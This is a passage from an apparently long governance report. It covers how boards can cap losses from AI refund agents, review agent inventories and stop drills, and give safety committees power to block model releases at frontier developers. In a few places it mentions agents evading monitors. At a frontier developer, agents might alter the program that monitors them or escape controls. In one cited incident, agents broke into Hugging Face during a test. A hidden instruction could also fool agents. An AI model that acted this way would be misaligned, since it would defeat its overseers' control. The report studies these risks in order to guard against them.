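= 50 × 2 × $400 × 30 = $1.2 million.

If staff could stop the agents in 5 minutes instead of 30, the maximum would be $200,000. Under the limits in the table, the decision would then stay with management instead of going to the board. Managers who want to keep the decision therefore have a good reason to find a faster way to stop the agents, as long as the board accepts only times that staff have achieved in a drill.

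The board can also work backwards from its loss limit. These agents could lose $40,000 a minute, so a limit of $500,000 gives staff 12.5 minutes to stop them. If managers doubled the number of agents to 100, staff would have 6.25 minutes.

The 30 minutes start with the first wrong refund and might consist of 20 minutes to notice the problem, 8 to find someone with authority to act and 2 to cut off the agents. Cutting off the agents in 30 seconds instead would save only $60,000, whereas noticing the problem in 10 minutes would save $400,000. Finding someone with authority to act can also take much longer than planned, as it did when OpenAI's staff were slow to end a training run in September.

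The result is a true maximum only if the company's systems enforce the other figures. If $400 is just the average refund and the agents can pay up to $10,000, they could lose $30 million in half an hour. IMDA prefers limits in the software around an agent to written instructions, which the agent might not follow. It describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each month's run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and separate hardware blocks anything outside the limits. The retailer could have its payment system refuse to pay more than $150,000 an hour across all 50 agents. The agents could then lose at most $150,000 in half an hour, however slowly staff reacted.

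Actual losses would usually be smaller. If one refund in ten was wrong, the retailer would lose $120,000 in 30 minutes and might recover some of it. The formula also leaves out harm that has no obvious price. If the same agents sent letters instead of refunds, they could send 3,000 before anyone stopped them, so the board would need to limit the number of people affected as well as the dollar amount.

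Having a person approve every refund would be impractical. The agents make 100 refunds a minute, so if each approval took 30 seconds, the retailer would need 50 people working without a break. Staff under that pressure would probably start clicking "approve" without reading. But if only refunds above $200 needed approval, and they made up 2% of the total, there would be two a minute, enough to keep one person fully occupied.

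### Why agents that use the same model can fail together

Fifty agents that use one model may all misread a refund policy in the same way at once, whereas clerks who misread it will do so in different ways and on different days. A misleading form or a fraudster's hidden instruction that fools one agent will probably fool the others. Evans and colleagues also point out that suppliers may update their models without notice, which can change the agents' behaviour overnight.

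The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, looked at a group of large financial companies in late 2025. APRA (2026) told the industry in a letter that some relied heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI, and that few had tested a way to replace a critical provider. APRA did not measure how often agents fail together, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

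The size of the largest likely loss depends on whether agents fail independently or together. Suppose that each of the retailer's 50 agents fails on 1% of days and loses the maximum of $24,000 before staff stop it. If the agents fail independently, five or more will fail on the same day about once in 19 years. If they always fail together, all 50 will fail three or four times a year, at a cost of $1.2 million each time. The average loss is $12,000 a day in both cases, so a manager who reports only the average would hide the difference between frequent small losses and occasional losses of $1.2 million.

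Real agents will fall between these extremes. The retailer could put half of them on a different supplier's model, which would halve the loss from a fault in either model. But both halves might still follow the same badly written refund policy, and it would have two suppliers to manage.

A maximum time for stopping an agent is a useful limit for directors to set, because a faster stop reduces the loss whatever the cause. Directors don't need to understand why a model failed, and staff can easily measure the time. The stop must also be usable in practice. If nobody remembers how to process refunds by hand, managers will hesitate to switch the agents off. IMDA warns of this loss of skill, and APRA expects companies to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports critical operations.

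### What the board should receive

Directors do not need a description of every agent. The company could immediately report to them anything that meets its rule for urgent warnings, and use a two-page quarterly report to cover the following.

| Item | What the report contains | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The number of agents in each class, and the maximum loss for each group | IT has issued more agent accounts than there are agents on the list |
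| Named owners | Any agent without a responsible person who still works there | One person owns 80 agents |
| Permission changes | New access, higher spending limits and changes of model | Many small increases for the same group |
| Out-of-scope actions | Actions outside an agent's authority, both completed and blocked | A sudden rise, or a long run of zeros |
| Stop drills | The slowest time since the last report, starting from the first wrong action | Staff knew the drill was coming |
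| Near misses | What happened, and what staff changed afterward | The same cause appears twice |

Regulators already expect companies to keep much of this information. APRA requires an inventory of AI tools and uses, with clear ownership from design to retirement. The Straits Times reports that the MAS inventory should record how the company approved each system for use and who is accountable for it. An earlier draft of the MAS guidelines also called for the inventory to show what each system depends on, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. With that information, a company could quickly find every agent that uses a faulty model.

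An inventory helps only if it is complete. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, issued and tracked by a central system and linked to a responsible person, team or supervising agent. It is then much harder to keep an agent off the list, because an agent without an identity cannot access anything. A board should insist that the final owner be a person, since nobody can question a supervising agent about its judgment.

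The number of blocked actions is ambiguous. If agents attempted 300 refunds above the limit last month and the payment system refused them all, the control worked, but something is causing the agents to attempt them. A report of zero attempts may mean that the agents stayed within the limit or that nobody recorded their attempts. For agents that need human approval, the board could also ask how often reviewers refuse and how long they take to decide. IMDA treats very few refusals and very fast decisions as possible signs that reviewers have stopped checking.

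The report can still miss an agent that stays within every limit but does harm by pursuing the wrong goal. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to reduce waiting times and does so by cancelling customers' unresolved requests. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, Sharma describes a purchasing agent that negotiates such low prices that an important supplier collapses. So each owner of an agent with significant authority should report the agent's target and what the company would refuse to sacrifice to meet it.

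### What regulators and directors' bodies advise

In their official guidance, IMDA, APRA and MAS all want companies to know what AI they use, name accountable people and remain responsible for systems they buy. IMDA and APRA also want people involved in the riskiest decisions. IMDA gives the most detail about agents, listing payments, permanent deletion of data and messages to outsiders among the actions that may need approval.

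The guidance is much vaguer about who should decide. IMDA makes a single group of "key decision makers" responsible for setting goals, permitted uses and limits on data, and that group includes board members, chief executives, managing directors and heads of department. A company could follow this advice fully even if a head of department made all these decisions and the board never discussed agents.

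Financial regulators often address the board and senior management together. MAS expects them jointly to set the company's risk appetite and policies for AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, proposed 12 practices and encouraged "the board and senior management" to refer to them (FSB, 2026). Regulators may do this deliberately because companies differ in size and structure, but each company must then decide which responsibilities belong to the board and which to management, and managers usually write the first draft of that division.

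APRA is clearer. It expects boards to understand AI well enough to challenge managers, and to oversee a strategy that fits the company's risk appetite. The strategy should have clearly defined triggers for acting when a system does not work as expected. A maximum stopping time could be one of these triggers, but neither APRA nor IMDA suggests a figure.

Some regulators have said little about deploying agents. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out principles for managing model risk at banks in 2023. They make the board responsible for the overall framework and call for an inventory of models, but they date from before agents were common. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, wrote to financial companies on May 8, 2026. Sparke Helmore's *APRA’s call to action on AI governance*, a law firm's note, presents the letter as echoing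 APRA's concerns. *APRA Sharpens Expectations on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026), an online summary, describes it more specifically as a call to strengthen defences against cyberattacks. If that is right, the letter would be of little use to a board deciding what an agent may do.

The advice on committees conflicts. The Business Times reports that MAS does not require a dedicated AI committee if existing structures work. Sanatkumar thinks boards may need a committee for risk and technology, and Evans and colleagues ask whether the company has a separate committee for AI risk. They differ partly because MAS is setting a minimum, while the others are describing what they consider good practice.

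Sources disagree about whether checking agents after they act is useful. Sharma argues that agents act too fast for later audits to be useful, and that boards should concentrate on an agent's goals and the points where it must pause for a person. IMDA also recommends pauses, but combines them with regular audits, and Dayos reviews a sample of its agent's decisions every two weeks. Whether an audit is enough depends on the action. A wrongly closed IT request can be reopened two weeks later, but an audit can't undo the publication of customers' medical records.

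The documents also differ in legal force. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. APRA warns that it will take enforcement action where appropriate. The MAS guidelines cover AI agents and take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

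Sharma and Sanatkumar give their own opinions, not those of the organisations that published them. Advice from firms that sell services needs extra caution. PwC's *Scaling AI risk management and governance* responds to APRA's letter by calling for an "AI-native operating model", in which a company redesigns how its people, technology and controls work together. APRA did not ask for anything so ambitious in its letter, and PwC would be well placed to sell the work.

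### An agent from a vendor

A company can acquire an agent without buying anything new. Suppose the retailer already uses a supplier's customer-service software, and an update adds an agent that can issue refunds. The purchasing department handled the contract three years ago, so no one has a reason to ask for approval.

Under the proposed delegation, an agent's origin does not affect its class. The retailer still has to establish what the agent can reach and how fast staff can stop it. If only the supplier can switch it off, and its support line takes four hours to respond, 50 agents with the same limits as before could lose $9.6 million. If the retailer can block their access to its payment account in 5 minutes, the maximum loss falls to $200,000. Managers can make that change without seeing the supplier's code.

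APRA found that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries. It also saw little evidence that contracts specifically covered audit rights, model changes or incident notices. If a supplier will not answer a question in the table, the retailer should assume the worst answer. That may be unfair to a careful supplier, but it gives the supplier a reason to reply.

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, is stricter: by default, it confines agents in purchased software to the supplier's own system, according to IMDA. The retailer could similarly let the new agent answer questions but not access the payment account until someone with the right authority agrees. MAS expects a financial company to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if the risk later proves too high.

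### A pilot that grows

A pilot is harder to control because nobody makes one big decision. The figures below are invented and assume throughout that staff take 30 minutes to stop the agents.

| Month | Agents | Actions per minute | Value per action | Maximum loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | $100 | $9,000 | The team |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | $200 | $120,000 | Management, with a report |
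| 8 | 30 | 2 | $300 | $540,000 | The board |
| 12 | 60 | 3 | $400 | $2.16 million | The board |

Each increase may seem minor to the people making it, but after a year the possible loss is 240 times as large. The delegation should therefore apply to the new total, not just the latest increase. Teams should also count together all agents that share a model or a payment account. Otherwise, a manager could keep each of ten groups of six agents below the limit, even though one fault could affect all 60.

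A written limit on the number of agents will probably fail, because the team has no reason to look at it again. It would be better for the central system to refuse new agent accounts once the team reaches its limit. IMDA's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB, calls the uncontrolled spread of agents a significant emerging risk and recommends expanding their use in stages.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is introducing coding agents in stages. In October 2025, it gave them only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It used this stage to fix practical problems, such as too many requests for human approval. After adding central monitoring and testing its defences, it is now extending the agents to other agencies, and then to contractors. A board could approve the stages in advance and require evidence before managers move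 from one to the next.

### Internal deployment at a frontier developer

The maximum-loss formula would assign a low class to agents that a frontier developer uses only internally, because they spend little money. The Hugging Face break-in showed that this would be a serious mistake.

The other reserved combinations are better choices. An agent with internet access may be able to enter another organisation's systems or send the company's models outside the company, and nobody can reliably undo either. An agent that writes the developer's software may also be able to change the program that monitors it. How quickly the company can stop an agent matters little once the agent has copied a password or started a program on someone else's computer, because switching off the agent does not invalidate the password or stop the program.

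The board of a frontier developer cannot individually approve thousands of research jobs run by AI agents. It could instead approve a set of permissions for each new model, such as running code in an isolated environment without internet access, and decide any request to exceed them itself. Managers could tighten the permissions at any time without the board's approval.

Switching to a more capable model should count as a new decision even if the agent's permissions stay the same. The old model may have had access to the company's code but lacked the skill to misuse it. IMDA similarly says that changing an agent's model may require a full review. To keep the number of decisions manageable, the board could review only models that cross one of the company's capability thresholds or do much better than their predecessors on tests of hacking or escaping controls.

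Tencent, a Chinese company that builds its own models, relies more on the individual engineer. Its coding agent can read files freely but by default needs permission to edit them, run commands or use the network. Even after the engineer has approved a command, the agent can ask again if a new version looks suspicious. This may work well for an engineer at a keyboard, but not for a test with 1,200 agents, which would produce far too many requests for anyone to read.

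### The objection that board approval is too slow

Managers could reasonably complain that a competitor will have its agents working before the next board meeting. The Australian regulator APRA also tells companies that failing to embrace AI may put them at a strategic disadvantage.

The delay could also cost more than it saves. Suppose a six-week wait for approval costs the retailer $20,000 a week in lost savings, or $120,000 in all. The wait is then worthwhile only if it prevents a $1.2 million loss that has more than a 10% chance of happening, and for many refund agents the chance may be lower.

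But under a limit of $500,000, managers could start 20 of the 50 agents while waiting for the board, since the maximum loss would be $480,000 even if stopping them took 30 minutes. If managers cut the stopping time to 5 minutes, they could start all 50 without the board's approval. For urgent cases where no such change would bring the possible loss under the limit, the board could authorise a committee to decide within a week.

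Using fewer agents may not make irreversible and grave risks acceptable. If a hospital wants an agent to change patients' drug doses without a doctor's approval, it is reasonable to wait six weeks for the board's decision.

### The objection that existing risk rules are enough

Companies already have rules for spending, purchasing, privacy and cybersecurity, so directors may see no need for another set. Regulators give this view some support. APRA said when it announced its letter that it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage, and MAS lets companies use their existing structures.

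But APRA also criticises companies for treating AI risk as "just another technology". It found that they had not yet adapted their access controls to agents. The two positions are compatible, because a company can keep its existing rules and still find that some of the numbers in them no longer make sense.

The retailer's old rule might have let a clerk approve refunds of up to $400. A clerk who handles 20 refunds an hour could lose at most $8,000 an hour, so no one thought to limit the number of refunds. Under the same rule, the 50 agents could lose $2.4 million an hour. The rule relied on clerks being slow, and the company can repair it by adding a limit on the total refunded each hour and a stopping time.

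A company whose agents only write drafts may not need to change anything yet. It should still keep a list of its agents and check their permissions from time to time, because a supplier's update could give one of them access to a payment account.

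## Board committees with the power to stop a release

The board of a frontier developer can decide for itself whether to release a new model, or leave the decision to a committee of directors who oversee AI safety. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even when the company's rules would allow it. Few other developers have said publicly that any group of directors has this power.

### Four powers that people confuse

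A company that announces "board oversight" of AI safety may mean any of four powers.

| Power | What directors can do with it | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Read the safety tests before a release | Managers release the model over the directors' objections |
| To advise | Give managers an opinion before they decide | Managers ignore advice that would cost them a launch |
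| To veto | Refuse the release | Managers leave out the worst test result, so the directors approve |
| To dismiss the chief executive | Replace someone who hides evidence or defies a veto | Directors accept a bad release because a dismissal would do more damage |

Informing directors about a danger has some value by itself, because directors who have read about it cannot later tell a court that they never knew. Advice carries more weight if managers who reject it must explain why in writing.

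A calculation with invented figures shows how the powers depend on one another. Suppose managers want to release a dangerous model. A committee with a veto stops them only if the evidence reaches it, it recognises the danger and the managers obey. Take the 41% chance that a warning survives four levels of management, and suppose that the committee recognises the danger 80% of the time and managers obey 95% of vetoes. The chance of stopping the release is

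0.41 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.31.

If the committee could only advise, and managers took its advice 40% of the time, the chance would be 13%. A credible threat of dismissal might make managers obey every veto, but that would add less than two percentage points. A direct channel that brought 70% of warnings to the committee would raise the chance to 53%.

On these figures, a veto is worth much more than advice, and the next thing to improve is the committee's information. The factors also affect each other. Managers who fear a veto have more reason to keep bad news from the committee, and a chief executive nobody can dismiss may obey far fewer than 95% of vetoes.

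### What OpenAI agreed to in October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised itself into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General (2025) set out OpenAI's commitments in a memorandum dated October 27. The Delaware Department of Justice announced largely the same commitments the next day in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

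Under both agreements, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. The California memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.

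The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend every meeting of its board and board committees and receives whatever safety information its directors receive. This right to information is strong, but it covers only what managers send to the directors. If nobody tells the directors about an improvised message board for AI agents, Kolter won't hear about it either.

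The company's directors, not the committee, can dismiss the chief executive. The nonprofit's board appoints those directors and can remove them. This power comes with a special class of share, so the nonprofit would keep it even if it sold its 26% stake, according to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). They could punish directors who delayed a profitable model, although the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

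### The rule that only the mission counts

The board of a public benefit corporation normally decides how to weigh shareholders' interests against those of society, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. But on safety and security, OpenAI's corporate charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the break-even formula for a hold, this rule would remove shareholders' lost profits from C, the cost of the hold, and so lower the probability at which the hold is worth ordering.

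But the rule has a gap. A director could argue that OpenAI needs the revenue from a launch to pursue its mission, or that a delay would help a less careful rival. The director could be sincere in making either argument, but both bring commercial considerations back into the decision.

The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity, including through safe development. Fortune (2026) quotes the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who objects that neither the nonprofit's mission statement nor the company's explicitly refers to safety, which he says will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. But under the memorandum the directors have special duties on safety, so the omission may matter less than he fears.

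The attorneys general can enforce these commitments. Not For Private Gain reads the agreements as allowing them to intervene if the committee lets a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. The nonprofit must also notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, though it does not need the attorney general's consent. This makes the committee harder to weaken quietly than one that exists only by board resolution.

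### Whether OpenAI met the one-year deadline

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* justifies the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". But it means that the directors who are supposed to supervise the company for the nonprofit are mostly supervising themselves. The agreements therefore gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to add a second director who served only the nonprofit.

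In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added two directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, but both also joined the company's board. The second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, joined on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

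*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which asks for at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's version is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI's own account supports that reading, since it describes a director who would "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone. But "current" could equally mean anyone in office when the year ends, and neither attorney general appears to have objected.

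With the appointment, two of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit only on its board and not on the company's. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of the other nine to remove a director of the company, and one of those nine is Sam Altman, the chief executive.

Christiano does not need managers to explain the danger of AI to him. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. He also asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify, but his own committee publishes little they could use.

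### Whether the committee has ever blocked a release

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter told the court the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" a delay. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

OpenAI apparently agreed to both requests, so this shows that the committee has influenced when models come out, but not that it has ever refused a release that managers still wanted. The testimony, as reported, did not cover which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. No public record suggests that the committee ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September. After Christiano's appointment, the news site TechCrunch asked OpenAI for Kolter's opinion of the company's approach to safety following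 the year's incidents, but OpenAI did not answer.

A silent committee may still be effective, because managers who expect a veto may fix a model before they submit it. But outsiders could not distinguish it from a committee that would approve anything. Kolter could largely settle the question without disclosing secrets by publishing how many models the committee reviewed each year, how many delays it requested and how long each delay lasted.

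Not For Private Gain, a coalition of groups that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, is more worried about the committee's resources. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that any staff work for them, although the California memorandum obliges the company to supply the people the nonprofit reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition also points out that the nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, a financial incentive that could favour speed over caution.

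The coalition lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. That goes further than the evidence, which shows that OpenAI monitored its agents poorly, but not that its directors considered profits when they should not have, or even that they made any decision about the tests involved.

The attack also shows a limit of any release veto, because the agents did their damage during a test of a model that no customer could use. The committee can oversee development as well as release, and it might have the power to require safer tests. But a committee that meets only when a model is ready to launch would have reviewed this model too late to prevent the attack. The committee should also have to approve internal deployment and the conditions for the riskiest tests.

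### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic distributes the four powers differently. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect and can remove some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually choose a majority. The trustees have no veto over a release. Under the safety policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, the chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, decided whether to release a model and had to tell the board and the trust.

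The trust thus cannot veto a release, and it can dismiss a chief executive only indirectly. If the trustees think a model is too dangerous, they can replace directors, who can then overrule or replace the chief executive. That may take weeks, while a release takes a day. The trust is better suited to dealing with a chief executive who is careless year after year than to stopping a single bad launch.

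Anthropic's trustees are more independent than their counterparts at OpenAI, where most of the directors who can remove the company's board also sit on it. But a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic would be safer if its board gave a committee a veto over releases, and OpenAI would be safer if fewer of the directors who can remove the company's board were also members of it.

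### When one shareholder controls the votes

Independent directors have a weaker position at the other large developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has absorbed his AI company, xAI. In a Delaware company, shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. If a committee vetoed one of Meta's models, Zuckerberg could start replacing its members the next day.

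The committee still has some leverage. Its members can insist on written test results and record their reasons for refusing a release, so the controlling shareholder has to overrule them openly. They can also resign. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices. A public resignation over safety could alarm customers, staff and regulators, although a director can resign only once.

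A safety committee at a controlled company can veto a release only while the controlling shareholder tolerates it, unless he is bound in advance. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook (now Meta) to create an independent privacy committee of its board as part of a settlement. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and only a supermajority can remove them. A controlling shareholder could voluntarily accept the same terms for a safety committee by writing them into the company's charter, as long as he could not later repeal them with his own votes.

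### How twelve developers' frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rates the published safety frameworks of 12 developers. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and backed each score with reasons and any relevant quotations.

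OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, scored 10% or less. But Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Most of the frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

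The ratings measure what companies promise in a particular document, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Alphabet has board committees that consider risk, even if Google's AI framework leaves them out, and a criterion about committees largely misses Anthropic's trust, which is a serious constraint. OpenAI scored 90% but still had the failures of May to July 2026. The criteria also follow a model of good practice that SaferAI's own staff had helped to write, and another group might have given more weight to a veto than to whether a committee exists.

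Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain considers weaker than the older Preparedness Framework, partly because it deals mostly with models released outside the company. As of September, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025. That framework therefore understated the strength of OpenAI's formal arrangements, because it still did not mention the committee's place in the nonprofit or its power under the agreements to stop a release.

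### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used the greatest of the four powers on November 17, 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive. They said they did so because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

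Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the episode as proof that commercial interests defeated a structure meant to protect the mission. That is partly right, because the employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed. But the directors had also asked staff and investors to accept the removal of a popular chief executive without an explanation, and a board that had a good one might have kept more of its staff.

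The directors later gave fuller accounts. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four and then OpenAI's chief scientist, testified in 2025 that, at the request of independent directors, he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.

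These accounts explain why the directors stopped trusting Altman. They do not prove that he deliberately deceived the board, since Toner was describing a dispute she had taken part in and some of Sutskever's evidence was second-hand. They also do not identify a dangerous release that a better-informed board would have stopped.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

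OpenAI has not published the full report, and the summary doesn't establish whether Altman's particular statements to the board were accurate. The summary is also compatible with Toner's account, because directors can lose trust in someone partly over what he told them about safety without believing that any product is unsafe. The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not resolve the matter either, because it decided only that Musk had sued too late.

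The case shows how hard it is to use the power to dismiss a chief executive, though it is a poor test of a safety veto because the directors were not trying to stop a release. Before a dismissal, a board needs written findings, the chief executive's answer to them, a successor who has agreed to serve and an explanation it can give staff the same day. A board that lacks these may find that it can block a model's release but cannot remove the chief executive who wants it. It would do better to use the veto first, because if the chief executive defies it, the directors will have a reason for dismissal that everyone can understand.

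### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control under the two-page text, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

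1. Internal controls should monitor models' abilities and alignment, and prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team should check that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator should check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this, receive reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensure that managers fix the problems.

The fourth layer gives directors a right to information that does not depend on the chief executive, which is more than companies promised in most of the rated frameworks. It does not mention a veto. A committee that has to "ensure" a repair arguably needs the power to hold back a model until managers make the repair, but a company could comply by having a committee that only asks for progress reports. Mascellino's account also does not define independence.

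The accord creates no legal obligation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called it morally binding and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

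CNA (2026) reports that officials and the companies set a timetable on December 3. By December 31, each company should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review the company's compliance.

Because of the order of the dates, managers at a company that sets up a new committee may choose the auditor before the committee has met. This is a problem because the auditor is supposed to tell the committee whether managers are doing their job. Directors could avoid it by holding the committee's first meeting in December, or by making the auditor's first contract short and choosing the next auditor themselves.

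### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, sets out four kinds of responsibility that companies should assign for the most serious risks. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages these risks, and executives own them. An executive such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors the risk management, and someone else, such as an internal auditor, provides assurance.

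The code separates these roles more carefully than the accord does. The executive who monitors the risks cannot also run research or product development, so the person who wants the launch does not also assess its danger. Companies must also give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's critics say its committee lacks these resources. But the code does not require the overseers to have a veto, so a developer can comply with a committee that never votes on a release. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

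### Should the law require a committee with a veto?

One argument for a legal requirement is that, without it, the managers who want to launch a model also design the committee, and they can propose weakening it when it gets in their way. A law would also apply to a careful company's rivals. US banking law is a precedent. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it has required large banking groups to have a board risk committee with at least one expert in risk management.

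The most obvious objection is that a law can't easily make directors ask hard questions, even if it makes them meet. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it collapsed in March 2023, and the bank had gone without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Boeing's safety committee met often but did not fix the company's record-keeping problems. Nobody has shown that board committees make AI developers safer, because few have existed for long and none has published its decisions in detail.

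A compulsory committee might do harm if other directors conclude that safety is no longer their concern, or if the public mistakes its approval for proof that a model is safe. Qualified people may refuse to join if they expect to be blamed for every accident, and there may be too few of them. When Christiano joined OpenAI's committee, he had to withdraw from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his job as a government adviser, so the public body that tests OpenAI's products lost some of his expertise.

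These objections apply most strongly to a law that only requires a committee to exist. A useful law would also specify the committee's powers. It could give the committee its own staff and direct access to researchers, and require its approval for releases and internal deployments above a capability threshold. It could let any two members hold a model for 14 days but require a majority for a longer hold. A few cautious directors could then get a warning checked without stopping a product indefinitely. The law could also bar a controlling shareholder from removing members over a safety decision, and require the company to publish the number of holds each year.

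Such a law should cover only large frontier developers, since a retailer's audit committee can oversee an AI agent that handles refunds. Lawmakers could begin with the duties to inform the committee and publish its holds, which are a small burden, and give the committee a veto after a year or two if the figures show that managers are overruling its advice. But a company could release a dangerous model in the meantime. It would be more prudent to require the veto at once at companies where nobody outside management can now stop a release, and relax the rule later if it proves unnecessary.

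## How directors without technical training can oversee AI

A safety committee with a veto will approve a dangerous model if its members cannot tell it is dangerous. Most directors have never trained or tested an AI system, and few have time to learn. They can still do much of the oversight themselves, because only part of it is technical.

### Three abilities

People tend to use "AI expertise" for three separate abilities: building or testing a system, judging whether an expert's claim about it is well supported, and deciding what risk is acceptable.

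Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an agent to answer customers' questions about medicines. Its engineers test the agent with 5,000 questions and find two dangerous answers. A director without technical training couldn't run that test properly, but might notice that all 5,000 questions were in English, although a fifth of the chain's customers write in Spanish. Engineers are also no better qualified than anyone else to decide whether two dangerous answers are too many, because that depends on what customers would do without the agent and what the company owes them.

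A board can hire people to build and test systems, but every director must be able to decide what risk is acceptable, because all of them vote on it and are accountable for the decision.

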